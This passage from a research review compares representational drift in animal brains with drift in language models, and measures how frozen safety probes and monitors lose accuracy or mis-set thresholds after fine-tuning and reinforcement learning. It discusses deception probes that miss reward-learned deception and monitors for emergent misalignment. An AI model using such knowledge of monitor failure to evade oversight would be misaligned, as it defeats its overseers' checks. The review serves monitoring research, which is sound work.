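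This reader kept its preferred place through complete changes of the input code. It failed over longer periods because the rule favors whichever places produce the most variation in the inputs. Making several readers compete kept their preferred places diverse, but the readers could still swap preferred places. The most durable versions added connections among the readers that stored how their activities normally relate. These connections could correct a reader whose activity didn't fit the others', and the group withstood far more drift than the single reader.

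That solution assumes that part of the system does not drift, or drifts much more slowly. The network must also reactivate the stored relations often enough, or the drift in between grows too large to correct. The solution comes from a simulation built from known mechanisms, not from recordings of neurons. The maze experiment shows that the code changed while the behavior persisted, but nobody in that experiment observed what reads the code.

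### Decoders outside the brain

In a brain-computer interface, electrodes record from neurons in the cortex, and a decoder outside the brain turns their activity into the movement of a cursor or a prosthetic limb. Like a probe, the decoder loses accuracy over time. Interfaces for people with paralysis still need frequent recalibration with new labelled data, according to *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics* (2025).

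*Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior* (Gallego, Perich and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to a test of frozen probes. Six monkeys reached for targets with a hand-held device over periods of about 20 to 750 days. The decoders predicted the monkeys' hand movements but did not affect them, so they put no pressure on the brain to keep its code readable. Decoders that took the recorded activity as direct input became substantially less accurate.

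Much of this loss came from the measurement. An implanted electrode picks up different neurons over time, so the decoder receives a different sample of the code even if the code is stable. The team reduced each day's activity in motor cortex to ten main patterns of joint variation, then aligned the days' signals with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two sets of signals as similar as possible. In one monkey, alignment raised the similarity between days from 38% to 93% of the similarity within a day. Fixed decoders that read the aligned signals worked almost as well as newly trained ones, even two years later.

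A flexible enough alignment might make any two signals look alike. To check this, the researchers distorted the patterns with a nonlinear function that kept many of their simpler properties. Alignment and decoding across days both became much worse, so the good results reflect a stable structure in the real data.

*Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* points out that this kind of alignment needs trials with the same start, end and number of time points, which everyday movement rarely provides. With a language model, developers can get matched data simply by running the same text through both checkpoints.

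*Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces* (Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that also aligns the main patterns of activity, but works without information about what the user is trying to do. The method was tested while monkeys controlled a cursor through the interface, during severe, abrupt disturbances to the recordings. The monkeys regained good control, sometimes better than after recalibration with labelled data. In a Carnegie Mellon University article, Degenhart likewise says that a change in the recorded neurons may make the signals unstable.

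Linear alignment may not work for every drifting code. In the piriform cortex, Schoonover and colleagues found that the relations between odors also changed. Two odors that produced similar activity at first might not do so a month later, and no rotation of the old code can produce that change. Schaffer (2023) disputes the general point in *Stable geometry is inevitable in drifting neural representations*. The odors in Schoonover's experiment were chosen to be very dissimilar, so they may have had few strong relations to preserve.

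When a monkey watches a cursor that the decoder controls, the decoder's errors affect what the animal achieves, and the brain can learn to produce activity that the decoder reads well. In the terms of the signaling game, the decoder is then a receiver with a share in the payoff. Orsborn, Moorman and colleagues (2014), in *Closed-Loop Decoder Adaptation Shapes Neural Plasticity for Skillful Neuroprosthetic Control*, let both the decoder and the brain adapt. Decoder updates compensated for changes in the recordings, while the brain developed its own code for the task. They found that control improved, that the skill lasted, and that the brain's ordinary movement networks interfered with it less.

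### What drives the drift

*Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* summarizes several proposed reasons why a model network can drift when it keeps learning after mastering a task. Qin and colleagues (2023) used noisy Hebbian learning, in which connections between neurons that fire together grow stronger. Many codes solve their network's task equally well, and noise moves the network among them. The population code rotates in a coordinated way, which preserves its overall structure. Ratzon and colleagues (2024) attribute drift to implicit regularization, training's tendency to favor some solutions over others that perform equally well. Their networks slowly moved toward sparser codes, in which fewer neurons are active.

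The two accounts differ on how long a frozen probe should keep working. If drift is a random walk among equally good solutions, more training always brings more drift. If training moves the network toward a sparser code, drift should slow as the network approaches that code, and a probe fitted late in training should last longer. The mouse recordings show no clear trend toward sparseness. Over the month, the share of parietal neurons with a preferred place stayed about the same, and so did the sparseness of piriform activity. But the maze mice had finished their training before the recordings began, so the recordings could have missed an earlier move toward sparseness.

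Farhad Pashakhanloo and Alexei Koulakov began with the piriform results. After *A Model for Representational Drift* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2022), they analyzed a two-layer linear network in 2023 and traced the drift of its hidden layer to the noise of stochastic gradient descent. The gradient of every batch is perpendicular to the directions in which the hidden code can rotate freely, but the falling-cat effect suggests how the code can still drift. Noise repeatedly pushes the network's function slightly away from its best value, training pulls it back, and each round trip can turn the hidden code by a tiny angle.

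Fluctuations of 1% are 20 times smaller than the changes in the cat example, so each loop would turn the code by about 0.003 degrees instead of 1.2. Noise makes loops in both directions, so the turns partly cancel. A million loops would turn the code by about 3 degrees, and a right angle would take roughly 900 million. Larger networks with more noise could drift at very different rates, but noise alone looks like a slow cause of re-encoding in a short fine-tuning run.

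*Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) models the piriform cortex with two processes. Connections fluctuate at random over days, which makes the code drift, while learning that depends on the timing of neural firing strengthens the current response each time an odor appears. Repeated exposure therefore slows the drift in the model, as it did in the mice. This agrees with the signaling game's prediction that a feature moves more easily if the data rarely involve it.

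New learning may be another cause. Schoonover and colleagues suggest that the piriform cortex constantly stores new smells and partly overwrites the old ones. Driscoll and colleagues tested a related idea by teaching two of their mice new wall patterns. The code changed more within a session while the mice were learning, but not detectably faster from day to day. Neurons that had recently responded to the old patterns were more likely than others to start responding to the new ones. So, at least in these two mice, the same neurons could acquire a second role without much extra disturbance to the first.

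### Drift or something else

The neuroscientists Sadra Sadeh and Claudia Clopath argued in 2022 that changes in behavior explain part of what researchers have taken for drift. Many neurons respond to running or alertness as well as to the stimulus. If a mouse is calmer in the third week than in the first, its neurons respond differently to the same picture, even though the code for pictures and the effect of alertness have not changed. Researchers who consider only the stimulus in their analysis will count this difference as drift.

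Driscoll and colleagues tested whether changes in behavior could explain the drift. For each neuron, they fitted a model that predicted its activity from the mouse's running, its position, the type of trial and the rewards. If only behavior had changed, a model fitted on one day should still have worked on another. Instead, the predictions got worse over time until they were no better than those of a model without any of this information. Trials with similar behavior had more similar activity, but this effect was small compared with the change over weeks. The test accounts only for what the team measured, and changes in boredom or attention might not show in how a mouse runs.

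Schoonover and colleagues reply that a varying internal state would make the responses fluctuate around an average, while the changes they saw kept accumulating. This argument rules out day-to-day changes in mood but not a slow trend, such as animals gradually losing interest in the odors. Their comparison of familiar and unfamiliar odors is more convincing, because both sets of responses came from the same neurons in the same sessions. A general change in the animals could explain the result only if it affected one set about twice as much as the other.

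The same comparison is evidence that the electrodes had not lost track of the neurons. Each neuron's electrical signature also stayed nearly constant, with a median correlation of 0.97 between the first day and day 32, whereas the signatures of two different neurons recorded on the same day typically had a correlation of 0.31. Behavior and measurement therefore account for some of the reported drift, including much of it in the motor cortex recordings, but probably not most of the drift in the parietal and piriform cortex.

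### From days to updates

A brain keeps learning, but a deployed checkpoint keeps the same weights, and so encodes features the same way, until developers update it. The drift rates from mice, in degrees per day, therefore have no direct equivalent in language models. Drift in a model should instead be measured against the number and size of the training steps in an update.

Training can adjust a native reader at every step, while the change in the writer is still small. A probe gets only the final checkpoint, by which point the small changes may have added up to a large one. In principle, developers could update the probe during training by saving many intermediate checkpoints and refitting it on each, using its own previous scores as labels. This would keep the drift between refits small, but the probe would also need redundant inputs, and an early error could spread to every later version.

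Drift is much easier to measure in a language model than in a brain. A probe reads every coordinate of the activation vector at a fixed layer, so the set of recorded units stays the same, and identical prompts rule out the changes in alertness that complicate mouse experiments. Researchers can also inspect the downstream weights that read these activations before and after the update, which no one has done for the mice in the maze experiments.

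The self-teaching mechanism transfers less well. Standard fine-tuning has no rule that restores a later layer's usual response when its input weakens, so a native reader doesn't learn to follow a feature that the update's data never use. Silent co-adaptation should therefore be most likely for features that the update uses often enough to train their readers. Readers of rarely used features are more likely to fail to follow them as they change, and testing the model's behavior would then reveal the damage.

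Rule and O'Leary note that most methods against forgetting in artificial networks keep new learning away from the directions that store old knowledge. Their own mechanism lets the code change freely and adjusts the reader to match, and they suggest that it could help engineers build networks that learn continually. The two approaches may preserve behavior equally well, but protecting the old directions tends to keep a frozen probe working, while Rule and O'Leary's mechanism would make the network more robust and the probe less accurate, because the probe isn't adjusted as the code changes.

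## Frozen probes tested after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Several studies have measured staleness in language models directly, by scoring the same prompts with a frozen probe before and after an update.

### Duan's benchmark

Duan ran this test on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, with four monitors. The harmfulness monitor uses WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests. The privacy monitor detects personal data in a prompt. The refusal monitor separates unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe, such as a question about killing a computer process. For the high-stakes monitor, Duan built synthetic prompts from templates that pair high-stakes and low-stakes situations on the same topics.

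All four labels describe the prompt, so the probes' errors can't come from labels that went out of date when the model's behavior changed. This is true even of the refusal monitor, which detects prompts that deserve a refusal, whether or not the updated model refuses them.

A cell in the benchmark is one combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe. Duan used two models, four monitors and twelve updates, and read six layers. At each layer, Duan fitted five probes, each on a different random 85% of the training prompts. That makes 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells, but Gemma had no public versions for three of the quantization methods, which left 2,520.

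Before the main run, Duan set three AUROC cutoffs. A cell was eligible if the probe's AUROC was at least 0.75 before the update, and all 2,520 cells qualified. A fall of 0.05 or more counted as a big drop. An AUROC below 0.70 after the update counted as an operational failure, regardless of the probe's earlier AUROC.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
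| Quantization (five methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning doesn't depend on Duan's cutoff for a big drop. At any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, big drops occur in under 7% of cells for quantization and over 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. Leaving out the synthetic monitor widens the gap slightly. Separate and merged adapters also failed in almost exactly the same cells, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how developers serve the adapter.

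The extra damage from QLoRA is harder to interpret. Duan trained LoRA adapters for general instructions, safety and removing personal data, but trained only a safety adapter with QLoRA. The 54% and 43% results therefore come from different training data as well as different methods.

### What the failure rates count

The privacy monitor had a big drop in 57% of its cells, compared with 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. These rates understate the risk from fine-tuning, because a third of each monitor's cells are quantization cells, which account for only 16 of the benchmark's 768 big drops. Even if all 16 belonged to the privacy monitor, at least 82% of its fine-tuning cells had a big drop. For the refusal monitor, the share is at most 12%.

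The privacy monitor did worse partly because it started with a lower median AUROC, 0.85 against 0.99 for the refusal monitor. Duan suggests another reason, that the model may represent the presence of specific personal details along directions in which activations vary little, and that fine-tuning displaces these directions more easily than those for broad properties like harmfulness.

The number of cells makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight trained adapters, four for each model, because a merged adapter has the same weights as its separate version. Duan's confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat each cell as a separate observation, although cells that share an adapter tend to fail together. Duan also retrained the safety adapter with different random seeds, and the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024. That rules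 out a single unlucky run, but tests on more models and more training data are still needed.

Duan refitted probes on the updated activations in 42 cells to find out whether the features had moved or merged. The refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. In most of these cells, then, a linear probe could still detect the distinction at the same layer, as re-encoding predicts. The median doesn't rule out a merger in some of the 42 cells or elsewhere in the grid.

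Duan also found that the high-stakes monitor's median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by almost 12 percentage points, although its median AUROC fell by only 0.014. But the test sets had at most about 150 negative prompts each, so a 1% rate allows a single false alarm, and the recall figures depend heavily on one or two prompts.

Some of the failures are predictable. Duan trained predictors to rank cells by expected loss, using only information available before testing the updated model, such as the layer, the type of update and the distance between the two classes in the old activations. For a family of updates left out of training, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for a table of averages from the other families. For an unseen language model, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64, so a developer with a new model would gain little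 over using the averages.

These experiments measured probes, and they are good evidence that fine-tuning re-encodes features. They did not measure the models' answers, so they leave open whether fine-tuning can re-encode features without changing those answers.

### Ranking can survive when the threshold fails

A deployed monitor also has a fixed threshold, and AUROC doesn't measure performance at any one threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept the probe and its threshold frozen across 16 updates between public checkpoints. Some updates turned a pretrained base model into an instruction-following one, and others replaced one release with the next. The probes' task was to detect harmful prompts, and their thresholds flagged 1% of harmless prompts before the update.

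The worst case was Mistral 7B, where the update from base model to instruction-following model raised the false-positive rate from 1.0% to 15.1%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Before the update, the probe at one middle layer flagged 5% of a set of safe prompts that sound unsafe. After the update, it flagged 48%.

Version 0.2 of Mistral 7B Instruct had the opposite problem. Recall at the frozen threshold fell from 74% on version 0.1 to 37%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. A developer who checked only the AUROC would have kept a monitor that now missed most attacks.

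Shire and Kim tested two of the updates on a second dataset, which gave 18 results in all. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by more than half in one. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes was stale. Nine of the ten increases were among the ten results from updates that started from base models. But the kind of update may not be the reason, because the probes for base models were fitted on plain text and the others on chat-formatted prompts.

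The failures look like the shifts and changes of scale in the earlier two-cloud example. Shire and Kim adjusted the harmless prompts' scores from before an update to match the mean and spread of their scores after it. In 57 of 63 tests on nine of the updates, this adjustment predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. Matching the mean alone did so in 46 tests. Refitting the probe typically changed its AUROC by less than 0.01, so the frozen probe had lost little ranking accuracy that a new direction could recover.

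A high similarity between the old and new activations does not guarantee that a probe's threshold will still work. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures the similarity of two sets of activations on a scale from 0 to 1 and is unaffected by rotations. CKA between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B was at least 0.99 at every layer tested, yet the false-positive rate roughly tripled.

It is puzzling that Duan found so many drops in AUROC and Shire and Kim found none. Both used WildGuardMix, and roughly half of Duan's fine-tuning cells for harmfulness had a big drop. The probes differed in several ways:

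- Shire and Kim fitted each probe on 3,200 prompts, while Duan used about 600 or fewer.
- They chose the layer where the probe worked best on the old model, while Duan counted all six layers equally.
- They averaged activations over many tokens, while Duan read only the last one.
- They used strong regularization, a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small.

At least two of these fitting choices seem to affect how much a probe degrades when the model is updated. In one set of updates, the AUROC fell by up to 0.11 at layers other than the chosen one, and by up to 0.16 with weaker regularization. Reading the last token may also make a probe more vulnerable to fine-tuning, because the model begins its answer there and fine-tuning trains the answers.

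### Features that the update trains

The signaling game predicts that a feature moves more easily when the update's data rarely involve it. The evidence from fine-tuning is mixed at best. In Duan's benchmark, safety training left the refusal monitor fairly stable, as predicted, but training on the removal of personal data did the most damage to the privacy monitor.

Shire and Kim's own fine-tuning runs give clearer evidence. They trained Mistral 7B with the same LoRA settings on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, and on two safety-training datasets, HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF. After training on Alpaca, the harmfulness probe's false-positive rate was about one and a half times its target at the worst layer. After PKU-SafeRLHF, it was 10 to 21 times the target. After HH-harmless, it was up to 34 times the target, though that dataset's training conversations contained some of the test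 prompts.

The updates that used the feature most therefore disturbed its probe most. However, the game compares codes under a fixed payoff, and safety training changes the payoff. It trains the model to respond differently to harmful requests, which can favor changes to both the activations that represent harm and the layers that respond to them. The prediction may still hold for updates that use a feature without requiring new behavior, but none of these experiments tests that case separately.

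The timing is also evidence against random drift as the main cause. The probe's original threshold worked less well after 25 steps of training on either safety dataset than after 400, whereas drift caused by noise in directions that training leaves unconstrained should increase with more training. Most of the movement came at the start, while the model was learning something new.

Very little of this movement was along the probe's direction. In the safety runs, the average activation for harmless prompts moved almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine between 0.035 and 0.06. But the total movement was so large that even this small component carried many harmless prompts over the threshold.

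### Reinforcement learning

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested a probe on public intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, from its reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

Their probe detects in-context binding, which is keeping track of which items in a prompt go together, rather than a safety property. Each prompt assigns a different task to each of several names, adds distracting text, and ends with a question about one name's task. The probe is used to predict that task from the activations at the last token. Ravulapalli and Chadha report its accuracy, the share of prompts it gets right, not its AUROC.

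The score of a probe fitted before the reinforcement learning fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The score of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss, compared with 98% in Duan's check.

Ravulapalli and Chadha rightly decline to attribute the recovered half of the loss to rotation and the rest to lost information. The gap between the frozen and refit probes could come from a shift or a change of scale instead of a rotation, and the refit probe's loss is only an upper bound on the missing information.

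The result has other weaknesses. It comes from one training run, and elsewhere in the same paper a refit probe shows no detectable trend across the reinforcement learning steps, which is hard to reconcile with a fall to 0.792. The model's own accuracy with ten names in the prompt also fell from 59% to 51%, so this is not a case of re-encoding that leaves behavior unchanged.

Reinforcement learning usually follows other kinds of training and may not be the most disruptive stage. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study that tested frozen probes through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B. Most of the gap between frozen and refit probes was already present by the end of the supervised stage. In another study they describe, updates to post-trained models moved a frozen threshold less than updates to base models did.

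*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), citing work by Taufeeque and colleagues on deception probes, reports a much worse result. After reinforcement learning that never used the probe's score, the mean AUROC across four models was 0.376 on texts outside the probe's domain. This is below chance, so on average the probes ranked deceptive texts below honest ones. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.261.

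*The Truth Was Never Gone* questions whether such probes measure truth, which offers another possible explanation besides re-encoding. Researchers often fit them by telling a model to be honest in some prompts and to deceive in others, so the probe may learn to recognize the instruction. A model that learned to deceive because training rewarded it receives no such instruction. A probe that relies on the instruction would therefore fail even if the way the model represents truth had not changed.

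### Harmfulness across a whole training run

The checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B also show how the direction for harmfulness changes from the start of pretraining. This direction can be defined simply as the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. At layer 15, it changes gradually within each phase of training and more abruptly between phases. The largest single change comes with supervised fine-tuning. It then stays almost the same through preference training and into the final model.

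Each of seven kinds of harm, from violence to violations of privacy, has its own direction, and all seven directions change at the same times. The average activation for harmless prompts changes with them. If training were re-encoding only harmfulness, there would be no reason for that average to change too. The pattern looks more like a change in the coordinates of the whole layer, though nobody has shown that a single rotation accounts for it.

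A frozen direction can still work after further training. Directions extracted after about 80,000 steps of pretraining separate harmful from harmless prompts in the finished model, but those from the first 10,000 steps do not.

However, the AUROC is already very high in the untrained model, with random weights, because the harmful and harmless prompts in the test use different words. When the harmless prompts are close copies of the harmful ones with the harmful content replaced, the untrained model scores near chance. A probe that responds to vocabulary could therefore keep scoring well through many updates without reading anything the model has learned about harm, and its stability would be little evidence of whether the feature had changed.

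### Steady accuracy with shrinking margins

Refit probes can also give false reassurance. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, refitted probes at 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. The probes distinguished morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". Their accuracy reached about 0.95 by step 4,000 and stayed there until the last checkpoint, at step 36,000.

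Reblitz-Richardson then added random noise to the activations, in steps from 0.1 to 10, and recorded the level at which accuracy fell below 0.6. In the early layers, this level averaged 10.0 at step 4,000 and 1.8 at step 36,000. In the late layers, it stayed at 10.0 throughout. The two classes were still separable in the early layers, but it took much less noise to bring accuracy below 0.6.

The choice of fine-tuning data similarly affected how much noise the probes could tolerate, but hardly affected their accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson trained separate copies of the model on moral stories, on blunt statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on ordinary text. Probes refit to each copy had nearly identical accuracy, between 0.74 and 0.75. Averaged over all layers, the noise they could tolerate was 7.4 after the stories and 6.9 after the ordinary text, but only 5.6 after the blunt statements.

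If a feature has a smaller margin, a later update of the same size should harm a frozen probe more. A refit probe's perfect accuracy would then be a poor guide to how long the probe will last. This is a conjecture, because Reblitz-Richardson didn't test frozen probes. The noise levels are also in raw units, so if training made the early layers' activations smaller, the same noise would disturb them more even if the feature were just as distinct relative to their size. Measuring the noise relative to the size of the activations would settle the question.

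### Drift as the thing to monitor

The movement of activations is sometimes useful information. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, may start to give dangerous answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) detects it by measuring how far a model's activations have drifted along fixed directions.

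They begin with the model before fine-tuning and find seven directions, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, acceptance of correction, flattery and confidence. Each is the difference between the average activations under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to do the opposite. These directions then stay frozen. At each later checkpoint k, the team averages the activations for 115 neutral prompts and computes

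Δs_t = (h̄_k − h̄_0) · d_t

where d_t is the direction for trait t, and h̄_0 and h̄_k are the average activations before fine-tuning and at the checkpoint. A second model learns from earlier fine-tuning runs to predict the share of misaligned answers from these seven numbers.

The team tested this on 468 checkpoints from four models and three new datasets. It counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms on the 251 others, with an AUROC of 0.989. It missed 44% of the dangerous checkpoints when random directions replaced the seven traits.

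Δs_t is the same kind of shift that made the thresholds fail in Shire and Kim's tests. On its own, a shift toward "less harmless" could mean that the model has become more dangerous, or only that its activations have moved while its behavior stayed acceptable. Nghiem and colleagues can distinguish the two only because they had already measured the behavior of many fine-tuned models.

They also compared harmless and dangerous versions of the same fine-tuning data. The harmless version produced 72% as much drift as the dangerous one in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen, although almost none of the resulting answers were misaligned. The monitor still distinguished most of the checkpoints because it uses the pattern across all seven directions, not just the total distance.

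The monitor becomes less reliable when the model or the fine-tuning method changes. With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. Its standard version missed every dangerous checkpoint of a larger Qwen model, and it still missed 16% after the team recalibrated it with data from that model. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. It gave little advance warning, usually raising the alarm at the same checkpoint where the bad behavior appeared.

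Some updates destroy a distinction outright. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* fine-tuned three guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, on entirely harmless data. One of them, Granite Guardian, went from refusing 85% of the time to never refusing. The CKA similarity between its activations before and after fine-tuning fell to zero. CKA ignores rotations, so it would have stayed at 1 if fine-tuning had only rotated the activations. Because the model also stopped refusing, an ordinary test of its behavior would reveal the damage.

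*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) found that some changes to a model's safety training collapsed or rotated the separation between harmful and harmless content, while others left it intact. A scanner based on this separation classified 10 of 14 models correctly.

### The reported collapse after 1° of drift

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a far more alarming drop in its abstract, where a drift of about 1° reduces a toxicity classifier's AUROC from 85% to 50%. If real updates had this effect, hardly any frozen probe would still work after one.

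But Sahoo and colleagues didn't update a model. They took the last-token activations of two Qwen models, scaled each vector z to length 1, and added random noise:

z′ = (z + ε) / ‖z + ε‖, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The classifier failed at a σ of about 0.02, where σ is the typical size of the noise in each coordinate. The length of the whole noise vector is about σ√d, where d is the number of coordinates. The vectors had 896 or 1,024 coordinates, so the noise had a length of about 0.60 or 0.64. Random noise in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given vector, so it turned the activations by arctan(σ√d), which is 31° or 33°. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the same σ would turn them by 52°. The figure of 1° would be right only if 0.02 were the length of the whole noise vector.

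The kind of noise matters as much as its size. A model update applies the same weight change to every prompt, so a refit probe can learn the new code. Sahoo and colleagues drew separate noise for each prompt, which blurs the two classes together in a way that no refit probe can fully undo. By contrast, turning the whole code by 30° in the earlier two-cloud example lowered the AUROC only from 0.98 to 0.97.

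Sahoo and colleagues also tried adding one constant vector to every activation. At a length of 0.02, this vector turns the activations by only about 1°. But it changes every score by nearly the same amount, so it should hardly affect the AUROC. They report that every kind of drift led to near-chance performance at the largest magnitudes, but their theory doesn't explain why a constant shift would do that.

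Even random noise has a larger effect than the paper's own calculation suggests. The paper estimates a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 at the point where the classifier fails. For the typical score that the estimate assumes, this much noise would reverse about 5% of the classifier's decisions, far too few to reduce its accuracy to chance.

The paper acknowledges that its noise may not resemble real updates, and lists the size of real drift as an open question. More usefully, it warns that developers can't rely on low confidence to detect a broken probe, because the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 while its accuracy fell to about 52%.

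### The studies compared

| Study | What changed | Loss with a frozen probe | Result of refitting | What the study cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | Quantization and fine-tuning of two small models | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 2% of quantization cells, 43% of LoRA cells and 54% of QLoRA cells | Recovered a median of 98% of the loss in 42 cells | Whether the models' behavior stayed the same, or whether larger models react alike |
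| Shire and Kim | 16 updates between public checkpoints | AUROC changed by at most 0.006, but false positives rose from 1% to as much as 15%, and recall halved in one case | AUROC typically changed by less than 0.01 | Whether updates to base models are riskier, because the prompt format differed too |
| Ravulapalli and Chadha | Reinforcement learning on code | Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 | Accuracy fell only to 0.792 | Anything about a safety feature, or how much of the loss is rotation |
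| Reblitz-Richardson | Early pretraining, and fine-tuning on three datasets | No frozen probes | Accuracy stayed near 0.95 in pretraining while tolerance to noise fell in the early layers | Whether the lower tolerance reflects weaker features or smaller activations |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Fine-tuning on harmful and harmless examples | Drift along frozen directions identified dangerous checkpoints with an AUROC of 0.989 | No refitted directions, but new types of model or training required recalibration | Whether the directions still represent the same traits after fine-tuning |
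| Sahoo and colleagues | No update, only artificial noise | AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50 | No refit probes | The effect of any real update |

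## Whether the model's own readers follow a moved feature

A stale probe is evidence that a model's activations have changed, but it doesn't show whether the later layers now read those activations differently. This question matters most when the model still behaves as before.

### What co-adaptation requires

If the layers that write a feature and the model's own layers that read it have co-adapted, neither works well with the earlier version of the other. Developers who keep the old checkpoint can test for this by running a prompt through the early layers of one checkpoint, passing the activations to the late layers of the other, and measuring how well the combination works.

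Suppose the writer expresses a feature as a vector u and the reader responds with strength r · u. Before the update, u and r are both (1, 0). Three possible updates give these responses:

| What the update did | New u | New r | Old writer, old reader | New writer, new reader | New writer, old reader | Old writer, new reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the feature to another direction | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
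| Strengthened the writer and the reader | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Added activity that the reader ignores | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only when the feature has moved do both mixed pairs do worse than both matched pairs.

A mixed pair can also fail because the new writer no longer carries the information. To test for this, researchers can insert a connector between the two halves, usually a linear map from h to Mh + c, and fit it while both halves stay frozen. No connector can restore information that is gone, so a pair that fails when joined directly but works with a linear connector suggests that the new writer encodes the same feature differently. In the first row of the table, a connector that swaps the two coordinates brings the response back to 1. The connector has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself.

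### Cutting networks in half

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) found an early sign of co-adaptation between layers. They trained an eight-layer network to sort images into 500 classes, froze its first few layers, replaced the rest with random weights, and retrained those on the same images. When they kept only the first one or two layers, the new network matched the original's accuracy of 62.5%. It did worse when they kept layers up to the middle of the network, especially the first four or five. The loss disappeared when the lower layers were also allowed to train. They concluded that neighboring layers had co-adapted in a way that the upper layers alone couldn't relearn.

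The new upper layers in this experiment started from random weights. A native reader in a fine-tuned model starts from weights that already read almost the same code, so it should follow a small change much more easily.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the connector, which they called a stitching layer, in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned it into a measure, the stitching penalty:

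penalty = min_s L(A_(>ℓ) ∘ s ∘ B_(≤ℓ)) − L(A)

Here B_(≤ℓ) is the lower part of network B, A_(>ℓ) is the upper part of network A, s is the connector, and L is the error. For image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points. Without a connector, the joined network would fail even if A and B differed only in the order of their neurons. Separately trained networks thus seem to encode much the same information differently. The penalty was high when the lower part came from an untrained network and the upper part from a trained one, so the connector wasn't solving the task by itself.

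A high penalty is harder to interpret than a low one because it may mean only that the connector was badly trained. When *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) joined two vision models after the second layer and trained the connector on the final task, accuracy was only 25%. With two other ways of training the connector, it reached about 50%.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied co-adaptation in a version of Lewis's game with photographs. A sender network saw two images, one marked as the target, and sent one of 100 symbols. A receiver network used the symbol to pick the target. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similar each network's representations were for every pair of images, then correlated these similarities between networks. In sender-receiver pairs that learned to communicate, the two networks' similarities correlated at 0.98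 with each other but only 0.33 with those of the input image features.

The shared code had little to do with what the pictures showed. The similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. The networks succeeded 95% of the time even when the inputs were random noise. They only had to agree with each other, so an outsider who assumed that each symbol stood for a kind of object would have misread the code.

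However, these networks learned their code from scratch, while an update starts from a code that already works. Bouchacourt and Baroni also didn't directly test whether each pair had developed its own code, which they could have done by pairing senders with receivers from other runs.

### Joining checkpoints of one language model

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) applies stitching to language models. It learns a map between the residual streams of two models from the same family, so that computation can start in one and finish in the other. Two checkpoints of one model may not need such a map, because they share most of their training.

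Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, took checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B from before and after supervised fine-tuning, and joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other without any connector. Every combination produced fluent text. Fine-tuning can't have rotated the whole residual stream by a large angle, because the upper layers would then have received input they couldn't use.

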